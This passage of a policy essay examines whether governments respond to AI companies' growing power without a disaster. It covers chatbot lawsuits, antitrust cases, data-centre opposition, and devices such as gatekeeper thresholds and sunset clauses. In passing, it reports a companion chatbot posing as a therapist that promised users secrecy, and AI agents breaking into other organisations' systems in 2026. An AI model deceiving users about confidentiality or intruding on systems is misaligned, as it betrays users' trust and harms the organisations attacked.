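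The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the main high-risk rules will take more than six and a half years to go from proposal to application. The Act is also some evidence against the argument, because no AI disaster prompted it.

### Deaths of teenagers who used chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to one of them, killed himself. The public learned of it that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Other families then sued, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT sued OpenAI.

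Officials responded within about a year of Garcia's lawsuit. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. In October California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue for violations. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill that technology companies had fought and that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that autumn.

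Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement spared them a trial but also meant no appeals court would rule on whether chatbot developers are liable in the same way as manufacturers of dangerous products. Such a ruling could have restrained every AI developer.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and planned to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that users' private conversations were also for sale, including those of 2.1 million minors. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, had promised testers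 that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

The attorneys general of 41 states, including Republican Alaska and Democratic California, and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's platform (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform for more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. The states' objection probably contributed to that exclusion.

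The lawsuits contributed to the collapse of Character.AI, which was once worth more than $1 billion, but the company was never too powerful for society to refuse. In August 2024 Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion, a type of deal that mostly escapes merger review. Google was also a defendant and joined the settlement, but it kept the founders and the licence. The new state laws cover the largest developers too, but they regulate how chatbots treat children, and large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

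### Cloud computing and personal agents

No scandal has drawn attention to how a few companies are becoming intermediaries for what people do with AI. They are doing this partly through personal agents, which are AI systems that act for their users, for example by sending email or making purchases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month.

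In November the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), which argues that AI agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. An agent that books a trip also chooses which airlines its user hears about. It becomes harder to replace as it learns more about the user's habits and gains access to more accounts. Each new permission saves the user a little time, so no single one is likely to provoke an objection.

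Competition authorities have not ignored AI. They began most of the cases below without a disaster or scandal:

| Authority | Subject | Began | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Google's dominance of search | October 2020 | In September 2025 a judge banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's AI app, but let Google keep its browser |
| UK competition authority | Cloud computing | October 2023 | In July 2025 it found weak competition and recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft under newer powers |
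| UK competition authority | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | December 2023 | Dropped in March 2025 |
| US FTC | Big technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | January 2024 | Staff report in January 2025, which imposed no remedies |
| UK competition authority | Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic | 2024 | Dropped in autumn 2024 |
| US FTC | Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses | Late 2024 | Questions to Microsoft's competitors |
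| Italian competition authority and European Commission | Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp | 2025 | Italy ordered Meta to suspend the policy in December 2025 |
| European Commission | Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | November 2025 | Investigation under the Digital Markets Act |

The British decision on Microsoft and OpenAI shows that a company's influence can grow gradually without meeting the legal test for a merger. The competition authority could review the partnership as a merger only if Microsoft's control had risen from one legal level to the next. It concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control of its policy, although Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the meantime. Even this inquiry began soon after a dramatic event, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and Microsoft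 helped bring him back within days.

The WhatsApp case moved much faster. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from using WhatsApp's tools for businesses, which would leave Meta's own assistant without rivals there. Italy's order came about ten weeks later. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a similar measure, and Meta then offered rivals access for a fee. The case involved no deaths or public outrage, but the policy had a set start date and the rivals it excluded had lawyers to challenge it. When a company's position grows without such an announcement, regulators have no comparably definite policy to suspend.

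The Google case is the best evidence that a political response can address power over AI without a scandal to prompt it, though the case took five years. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But he barred Google from using exclusive contracts to distribute its AI app, as it had done with its search engine. Both sides have appealed.

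Authorities can also lose the will or the freedom to act. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the chair of its competition authority with a former head of Amazon's British business. Newspapers reported the change, but it did the government hardly any political damage.

### Opposition to data centres

The opposition to data centres is the strongest evidence against the prediction. No explosion or poisoning set it off, yet it has spread faster than any other American protest about AI. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counts at least 25 cancelled projects in 2025 and nearly 100 that met some opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks these fights, estimated that projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed in early 2026. Grist reports that more than 800 groups in 49 states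 are fighting about 1,500 planned data centres.

Data centres have drawn a response from both politicians and voters. State legislators introduced more than 300 bills about them in the first six weeks of 2026. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on new large data centres, according to *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (Salo, 2026). Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed council members who had approved a $6 billion project. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI is being built, a referendum prompted by tax incentives for such projects passed by two to one, and business groups challenged it in court. In Prince William County, Virginia, the issue had already led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats, and candidates of both parties now have to oppose new data centres to stand a chance,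 according to a campaigner's account in Fortune (2025).

Most opponents of AI data centres seem to be more concerned about local effects than corporate power. In a Gallup poll published in May 2026, 71% of Americans opposed having one near their homes, 48% strongly. Opponents mentioned electricity and water use, pollution, noise and higher bills. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* notes that only 53% would oppose a nuclear plant nearby. Grist describes the movement as separate local fights, in which even neighbours may have different reasons for taking part.

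Some commentators think opposition to data centres is about more than their local effects. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) presents it as a struggle over who controls AI. Another Brookings article calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for wider arguments about inequality, low taxes on technology companies and billionaires' closeness to politicians. This is plausible, because a person who distrusts Meta's influence in Washington can do little about it but can turn up at a planning meeting. To show how common this motive is, pollsters would have to separate it from local concerns, perhaps by asking whether people would still object to a data centre that was silent, used no local water and lowered their bills.

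This slow change probably drew a response because households see the cost in their electricity bill every month, just as people once regularly saw what railways charged them. A data centre also needs permission, so its opponents can organise around a hearing on a known date and press officials who depend on their votes, even though they cannot overrule OpenAI. A rising share of the world's AI chips gives opponents no such event to organise around.

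Their victories may not restrain the companies. A developer that loses in one county can apply in the next, and a shortage of sites could help the companies that already have the most computing power. Money can also settle the complaints. Salo reports that Republican governors in Montana, Wyoming and Missouri joined a pledge, arranged by the White House, under which developers pay their fair share of energy, water and grid costs. If that kept bills down, much of the opposition might fade while the companies went on growing.

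A national moratorium, by contrast, would limit how fast every developer could expand in the United States, whatever its supporters' motives. New York's law is a small step in that direction, and no disaster prompted it.

### The lawsuit and the polls

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

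If the lawsuit succeeds, it would restrict the companies' power more than any other response so far. It is too early to count it as a success, and an order to stop developing a technology would be an extraordinary use of consumer law. The lawsuit isn't a clear example of action without a trigger, because AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. But it mainly concerns a danger that the companies have been describing for years, and the harm it is meant to prevent has not happened.

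Polls suggest that many people distrust technology companies' power without making it a priority. In early 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 78% of Americans thought social media companies had too much power and influence in politics. Several of the leading AI developers run social networks, though OpenAI and Anthropic do not. Another Pew survey, published in April 2025, found that 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

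Respondents can express this kind of support without giving anything up. When Gallup asked Americans throughout 2025 to name the country's most important problem, very few mentioned technology compared with the economy, immigration and the government. Opinion like this is latent, in that people express it when asked directly but rarely raise the subject themselves. Data centres became an election issue in 2026 because they turned part of that opinion into a local yes-or-no question. The Gallup poll of May 2026 measured attitudes to the buildings, so it can't show that concern about the companies' power has risen too.

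### How well does the prediction hold?

| Development | Trigger within two years | Main response | Did it touch anyone's power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI nudification | Grok images, from December 2025 | EU ban, applying from December 2026 | Hardly, since most providers already complied |
| AI in hiring, credit and border control | None | EU rules proposed in 2021, delayed in 2026 to December 2027 | Not yet |
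| Chatbots and children | Lawsuits over deaths, from October 2024 | California law in October 2025; settlements in 2026 | Contributed to a small company's collapse; little effect on large ones |
| Dominance of search, extended to AI | None | Court order against Google, September 2025 | Yes, somewhat |
| Position in cloud computing and agents | Mostly none | Several inquiries, from 2023; Italian order to Meta, December 2025 | A little, in the WhatsApp case |
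| Data centres | None | Local refusals, lost elections, New York moratorium in July 2026 | Slows building but leaves control of AI as it was |
| Frontier AI development | AI hacking incidents, 2026, though the complaint is older | Lawsuit, November 2026 | Not yet |

Courts, regulators and voters have all responded to AI companies without a disaster or scandal, so the strict prediction that a response requires one is wrong. A weaker version fits the evidence better. Visible harms to women and children led to new laws within about a year, while the growth of a few companies mostly led to inquiries, and the most substantial remedy took five years. Data centres don't fit either pattern well, because they caused no disaster but gave people something specific to object to. A political response seems to require identifiable losers who can see what they are losing, and a disaster is only one way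 to create them.

Whether a harm draws a political response may depend as much on the cost of the remedy as on how visible the harm is. The nudification ban, California's chatbot law and California's 2025 law on safety frameworks all required fairly little of the largest developers, and the safety frameworks law passed without a disaster. The AI hacking incidents of 2026 were highly visible, but stopping them by law could have been expensive for the leading companies, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. If cheap remedies pass and expensive ones stall, with or without a scandal, then gradual change explains less of the political inaction than the argument implies, and the companies' ability to resist explains more.

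Most of these cases are well known because somebody responded to them, so they are not a random sample. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has more than a thousand entries, and only a handful led to a law. The record is also short, and several of the slow inquiries could still end in strong decisions. The Google case looked as inconclusive in its third year as some of these inquiries do now.

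## What can prompt action before a crisis?

Slow changes have drawn a response when identifiable people could see what they were losing, or when officials could cite a number. Several legal and political devices are meant to create these conditions by setting a date or number in advance at which somebody has to act. Governments have used all of them, but rarely against power over AI.

### Numbers that officials must answer for

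A published indicator is most useful if somebody has to respond to it. When British inflation is more than one percentage point away from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter explaining why and saying what the Bank will do. The governor wrote the first letter in 2007, ten years after the duty began, and governors have written many since. The duty ensures a public explanation, though the Bank would probably have raised interest rates in 2022 without it.

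Publicity can also prompt action when no one is required to respond. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, though other environmental rules tightened in the same years and some firms only changed how they estimated their releases. Congress itself acted only after a crisis, the 1984 chemical leak in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people.

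For AI, a government could publish figures such as these every year:

- The share of the world's AI computing power that each company owns, and the share that each uses
- How many months the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one
- How many hospitals and public agencies could replace their main AI supplier within a year
- How often police and intelligence agencies search databases of people's movements and messages

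The question about suppliers has a yes-or-no answer for each agency, which may make a slow trend easier to see, as the chart of the frozen lake did. Companies would have to supply much of the data. Epoch AI, for example, currently has to estimate who owns AI chips. Someone would also have to be responsible for explaining the figures. For a century, the US tax authority published data on company size, but no official had to explain why the largest companies kept growing.

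### The European gatekeeper test

A legal threshold goes further than an indicator because crossing it creates duties without a new vote. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", which are companies that meet three requirements. The law presumes that a company meets them if it passes these thresholds:

| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
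| Important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |
| Entrenched position | Both user figures met in each of the last three financial years |

Forty-five million is about a tenth of the EU's population. The financial thresholds were a political choice. Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, said they roughly corresponded to the top half of an index of 50 leading companies, according to Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement*.

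A company that passes the thresholds must report itself within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. Once designated, the company has six months to comply. A company can also argue that its figures are misleading. Apple reported its maps and advertising services, and in February 2026 the Commission decided that neither was an important enough gateway to be designated, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *EU exempts Apple Ads and Apple Maps from DMA gatekeeper rules*.

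Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, nearly four years can pass between the start of a service's first year above the user thresholds and the date its first legal duty takes effect. In Epoch AI's example, two companies would raise their share of the world's AI compute from 20% to about 60% in that time. The European Commission can act sooner, because the law also covers companies that will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future.

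The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. By April 2026 the Commission had fined Apple and Meta and had not finished four other investigations. It concluded that the law had already made digital markets fairer. For example, more than 40 companies, most of them small, were using new ways to let people transfer their data. But the Commission was assessing its own work after only two years, and new services for users do not prove that the gatekeepers have become less dominant.

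The Digital Markets Act's user thresholds suit cloud computing badly, and they missed the two largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. AWS has about 28% of the world market and Azure has 21%, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. The European Commission had to rely on other evidence, such as how difficult it is for customers to leave. On 8 December 2026, nearly 13 months after the investigations began, it announced that both were gatekeepers in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

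Outages at AWS in October 2025 and Microsoft in November 2026 showed how many organisations depended on these providers. The AWS outage came a month before the Commission opened the investigations, so it may have prompted them. The Microsoft outage does not explain the result, because the Commission had already reached its preliminary view in June.

### Does the test cover AI?

Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* points out that the Digital Markets Act does not list AI as a type of service. According to ICLE, a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, the law therefore does not cover an independent chatbot unless the chatbot fits a category such as search engines or virtual assistants. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission will also apply the law to AI that a gatekeeper builds into an already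 designated service.

Personal agents may fit the category of virtual assistants well. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and gives access to other services, and an agent that books a flight does both. But an agent that first reached 45 million EU users in 2027 would normally face no duties until late 2030, unless the Commission acted early. By then many users might find it hard to leave.

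ChatGPT has already passed the threshold in another law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with harmful content and other risks. That threshold is also 45 million monthly users, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times as many. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a figure well above the threshold in October 2025. Even so, the Commission did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August 2026, ten months later.

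Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI to assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers data. None of these duties makes ChatGPT easier to replace. Stan (2026) notes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, but not the part that converses.

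### Thresholds for training compute

Several AI laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which developers have extra duties:

| Law | Duties began | Training compute, in operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ | Test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents |
| California's law on frontier models | January 2026 | More than 10²⁶, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
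| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | At least 10²⁶, along with other criteria | Identify and reduce risks |

The European threshold is a tenth of the other two. If the compute used for a developer's largest model quadruples every year, the developer crosses the European threshold about 20 months earlier.

These thresholds trigger duties without a disaster, but the duties concern safety. An absolute amount of compute is also a poor measure of concentration. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a growing number of developers above that threshold could mean that power is spreading. A threshold for concentrated power would have to be a share. For example, a government could require a review whenever two companies together held 25% of the world's AI compute, though no country has such a rule. In Epoch AI's example, the two companies would reach 25%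 in about nine months, well before they reached 84%.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so a power granted by that law lapses if they do nothing. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president would each independently back any given proposal 60% of the time. All three would back it 22% of the time. Without a sunset clause, opponents would need all three to repeal the power, so it would survive 78% of the time, compared with 22% if supporters needed all three to renew it.

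Legislators are much more willing to renew a surveillance power than to repeal one. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans, without a court order for each target. Congress renewed the provision in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Privacy campaigners wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans, but the House rejected this in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

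The 2024 renewal included 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), which reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the resulting figures show. The law also widened the range of companies the government could order to help, so a forced vote can expand a power as well as restrain it.

The next deadline was in April 2026. Fox News' *FISA showdown* (2026) describes two failed attempts to renew the provision in the House, followed by a 13-day extension. After a further extension, the House again refused to renew it on 11 June, and the provision expired the next day, for the first time since 2008. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates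 the intelligence agencies. The deadline let members who distrusted the new director act immediately, without waiting for a surveillance scandal.

The surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations stay valid until they expire, and the court had approved another year in March 2026. According to the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, the same court ordered Yahoo to keep cooperating after an earlier law lapsed in 2008, and Congress later clarified this rule.

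Nobody had much reason to hurry while the surveillance continued, and Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found Congress in no rush a month after the lapse. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the provision before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and others still demanded major reforms. If Congress does nothing by March 2027, agencies will generally need a court order for each target. That would be a real change and evidence that a sunset clause can work after years of renewals.

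A sunset clause can also weaken a restraint. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, so in 2004 the gun lobby only had to prevent a renewal. A company could defeat an AI law that has an expiry date in the same way.

Scheduled reviews can make officials examine a slow change, but they are weaker than sunset clauses because the law does not expire if officials leave it unchanged. The Digital Markets Act required a review by 3 May 2026. The European Commission asked the public about AI and identified AI and cloud computing as areas that needed attention, but decided that the law did not need revision. The European branch of the Open Markets Institute called this a missed opportunity.

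### A law that is easier to strengthen than to weaken

Reforms often erode after public attention fades, so California's 2020 privacy initiative limited how legislators could amend it. They can do so by a simple majority, but only if the amendment furthers the law's purpose. Weakening its protections would generally require voters' approval. The state's first privacy law, which legislators passed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, had no such limit on amendments.

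Legislators have since strengthened the law. In 2024 they added data about people's nerve activity to the information it protects, and in 2025 they required browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell a user's data. California might have made these changes anyway, so they are only modest evidence that the clause works.

Companies can still try to weaken California's privacy law in other ways. In 2025 the state's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses and the governor objected. Courts decide whether an amendment furthers privacy, and Congress could override the whole law. California's clause limiting amendments works because voters approved it directly. Most legislatures cannot copy it, because they cannot bind later legislatures with an ordinary law.

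Large companies can also protect their interests by making laws hard to change. In 2020, Californians approved an initiative that let Uber, Lyft and similar companies treat their drivers as contractors. The companies had spent about $200 million on the campaign, and the initiative required a seven-eighths vote in the legislature for most amendments.

### Bills written in advance

Preparation can help campaigners use a policy window, though it cannot create one. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect people from dangerous financial products, before most people saw the need for one. The worst of the financial crisis came a year later, and in 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act created the agency she had proposed, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

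Culpepper told Grossmann that successful policy entrepreneurs have tenacity in common. His example was Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner who spent years in court challenging Facebook and the rules for sending Europeans' data to the United States. He also credited Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, with using the Cambridge Analytica scandal to push through the Digital Markets Act.

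The scandal may have helped, but the European Commission proposed the act in December 2020, more than two years after the scandal broke. The Commission mentions earlier requests from the European Parliament and national governments, and conclusions from an expert group that had studied online platforms. This patient preparation probably contributed more to the gatekeeper test than the scandal did.

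Campaigners who failed may have been just as tenacious, but few people write books about them. Preparation can also take a long time to produce results. If a suitable opportunity arises every five years and a well-prepared group succeeds in one of four, the average wait is 20 years. The FTC waited about that long for its merger law. Other groups also prepare, as the AI companies did before the White House accord of 2026.

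For AI, campaigners could draft a law requiring companies to report deals in which they hire a start-up's researchers and license its technology. They could also draft rules that let people move their data and settings from one AI agent to another. Standing organisations can help by keeping the drafts current and the expertise in one place between opportunities for reform.

### Which devices have evidence behind them?

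| Device | Evidence from other fields | Status for power over AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published indicators | Some effect on factories' toxic releases | Private estimates exist, but an official who must answer for them is only a proposal |
| Gatekeeper thresholds | New duties and fines; effect on dominance unclear | In force for cloud computing, uncertain for agents |
| Compute thresholds | Too new to judge | In force for safety, only a possibility for concentration |
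| Sunset clauses | Many renewals and one lapse that has not yet stopped the surveillance | Only a possibility |
| One-way amendment | Six years of mostly stronger privacy law in one state | In force for personal data in California |
| Prepared bills | Several successes, which researchers chose because they succeeded | Possible now, but untested |

Of these measures, gatekeeper thresholds have the strongest case for restraining companies, because they have already forced large companies to change their products. A sunset clause with no long transition period is probably the most promising of them for restraining governments, although there is little reason to expect much from it, given the record of surveillance powers.

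### Gaming, small rivals and false alarms

Companies can deliberately stay below a threshold. Many French firms have 49 employees because several labour rules begin at 50. In 2001, Congress raised the size at which American companies must report a merger, and mergers between competitors increased among the deals that no longer needed a report. A company with 100 million users cannot hide them so easily, but it can dispute who counts as a user. The best protection is to let officials consider more than the numbers, as the Commission did with cloud computing, but this takes time and gives the company's lawyers more to dispute.

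Thresholds also become outdated, a form of drift. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, and a California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, but both arrangements still depend on officials paying attention.

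Early rules may burden small firms more than large ones. In the week after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained share. Much of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. A law can avoid part of the problem by exempting smaller firms, as the gatekeeper test and California's revenue limit do. But a company just over the threshold may then have the same duties as one many times its size, as with Booking and Alphabet, which are both gatekeepers.

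The hardest objection to answer is that officials may act on a wrong forecast. In 2001 American regulators feared that AOL would dominate instant messaging after its merger with Time Warner. They barred the merged company from offering advanced services such as video messaging until it opened its system to rivals. AOL's position weakened anyway, and regulators lifted the condition in 2003.

That mistake did fairly little damage because regulators could undo it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's dominance would eventually do $100 million of harm. A duty to let customers transfer their data costs $1 million and would prevent the harm in a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise occur. The duty is worth imposing if the chance of harm is above 4%. A break-up that costs $30 million and would prevent the harm in three-quarters of those cases is worth it only if the chance is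 above 40%. Governments can therefore justify modest, reversible duties on weak evidence, but need much better evidence for a break-up. But the modest duty would fail to prevent the harm three times out of four, and by the time governments have enough evidence for a break-up, the company may be able to prevent one.
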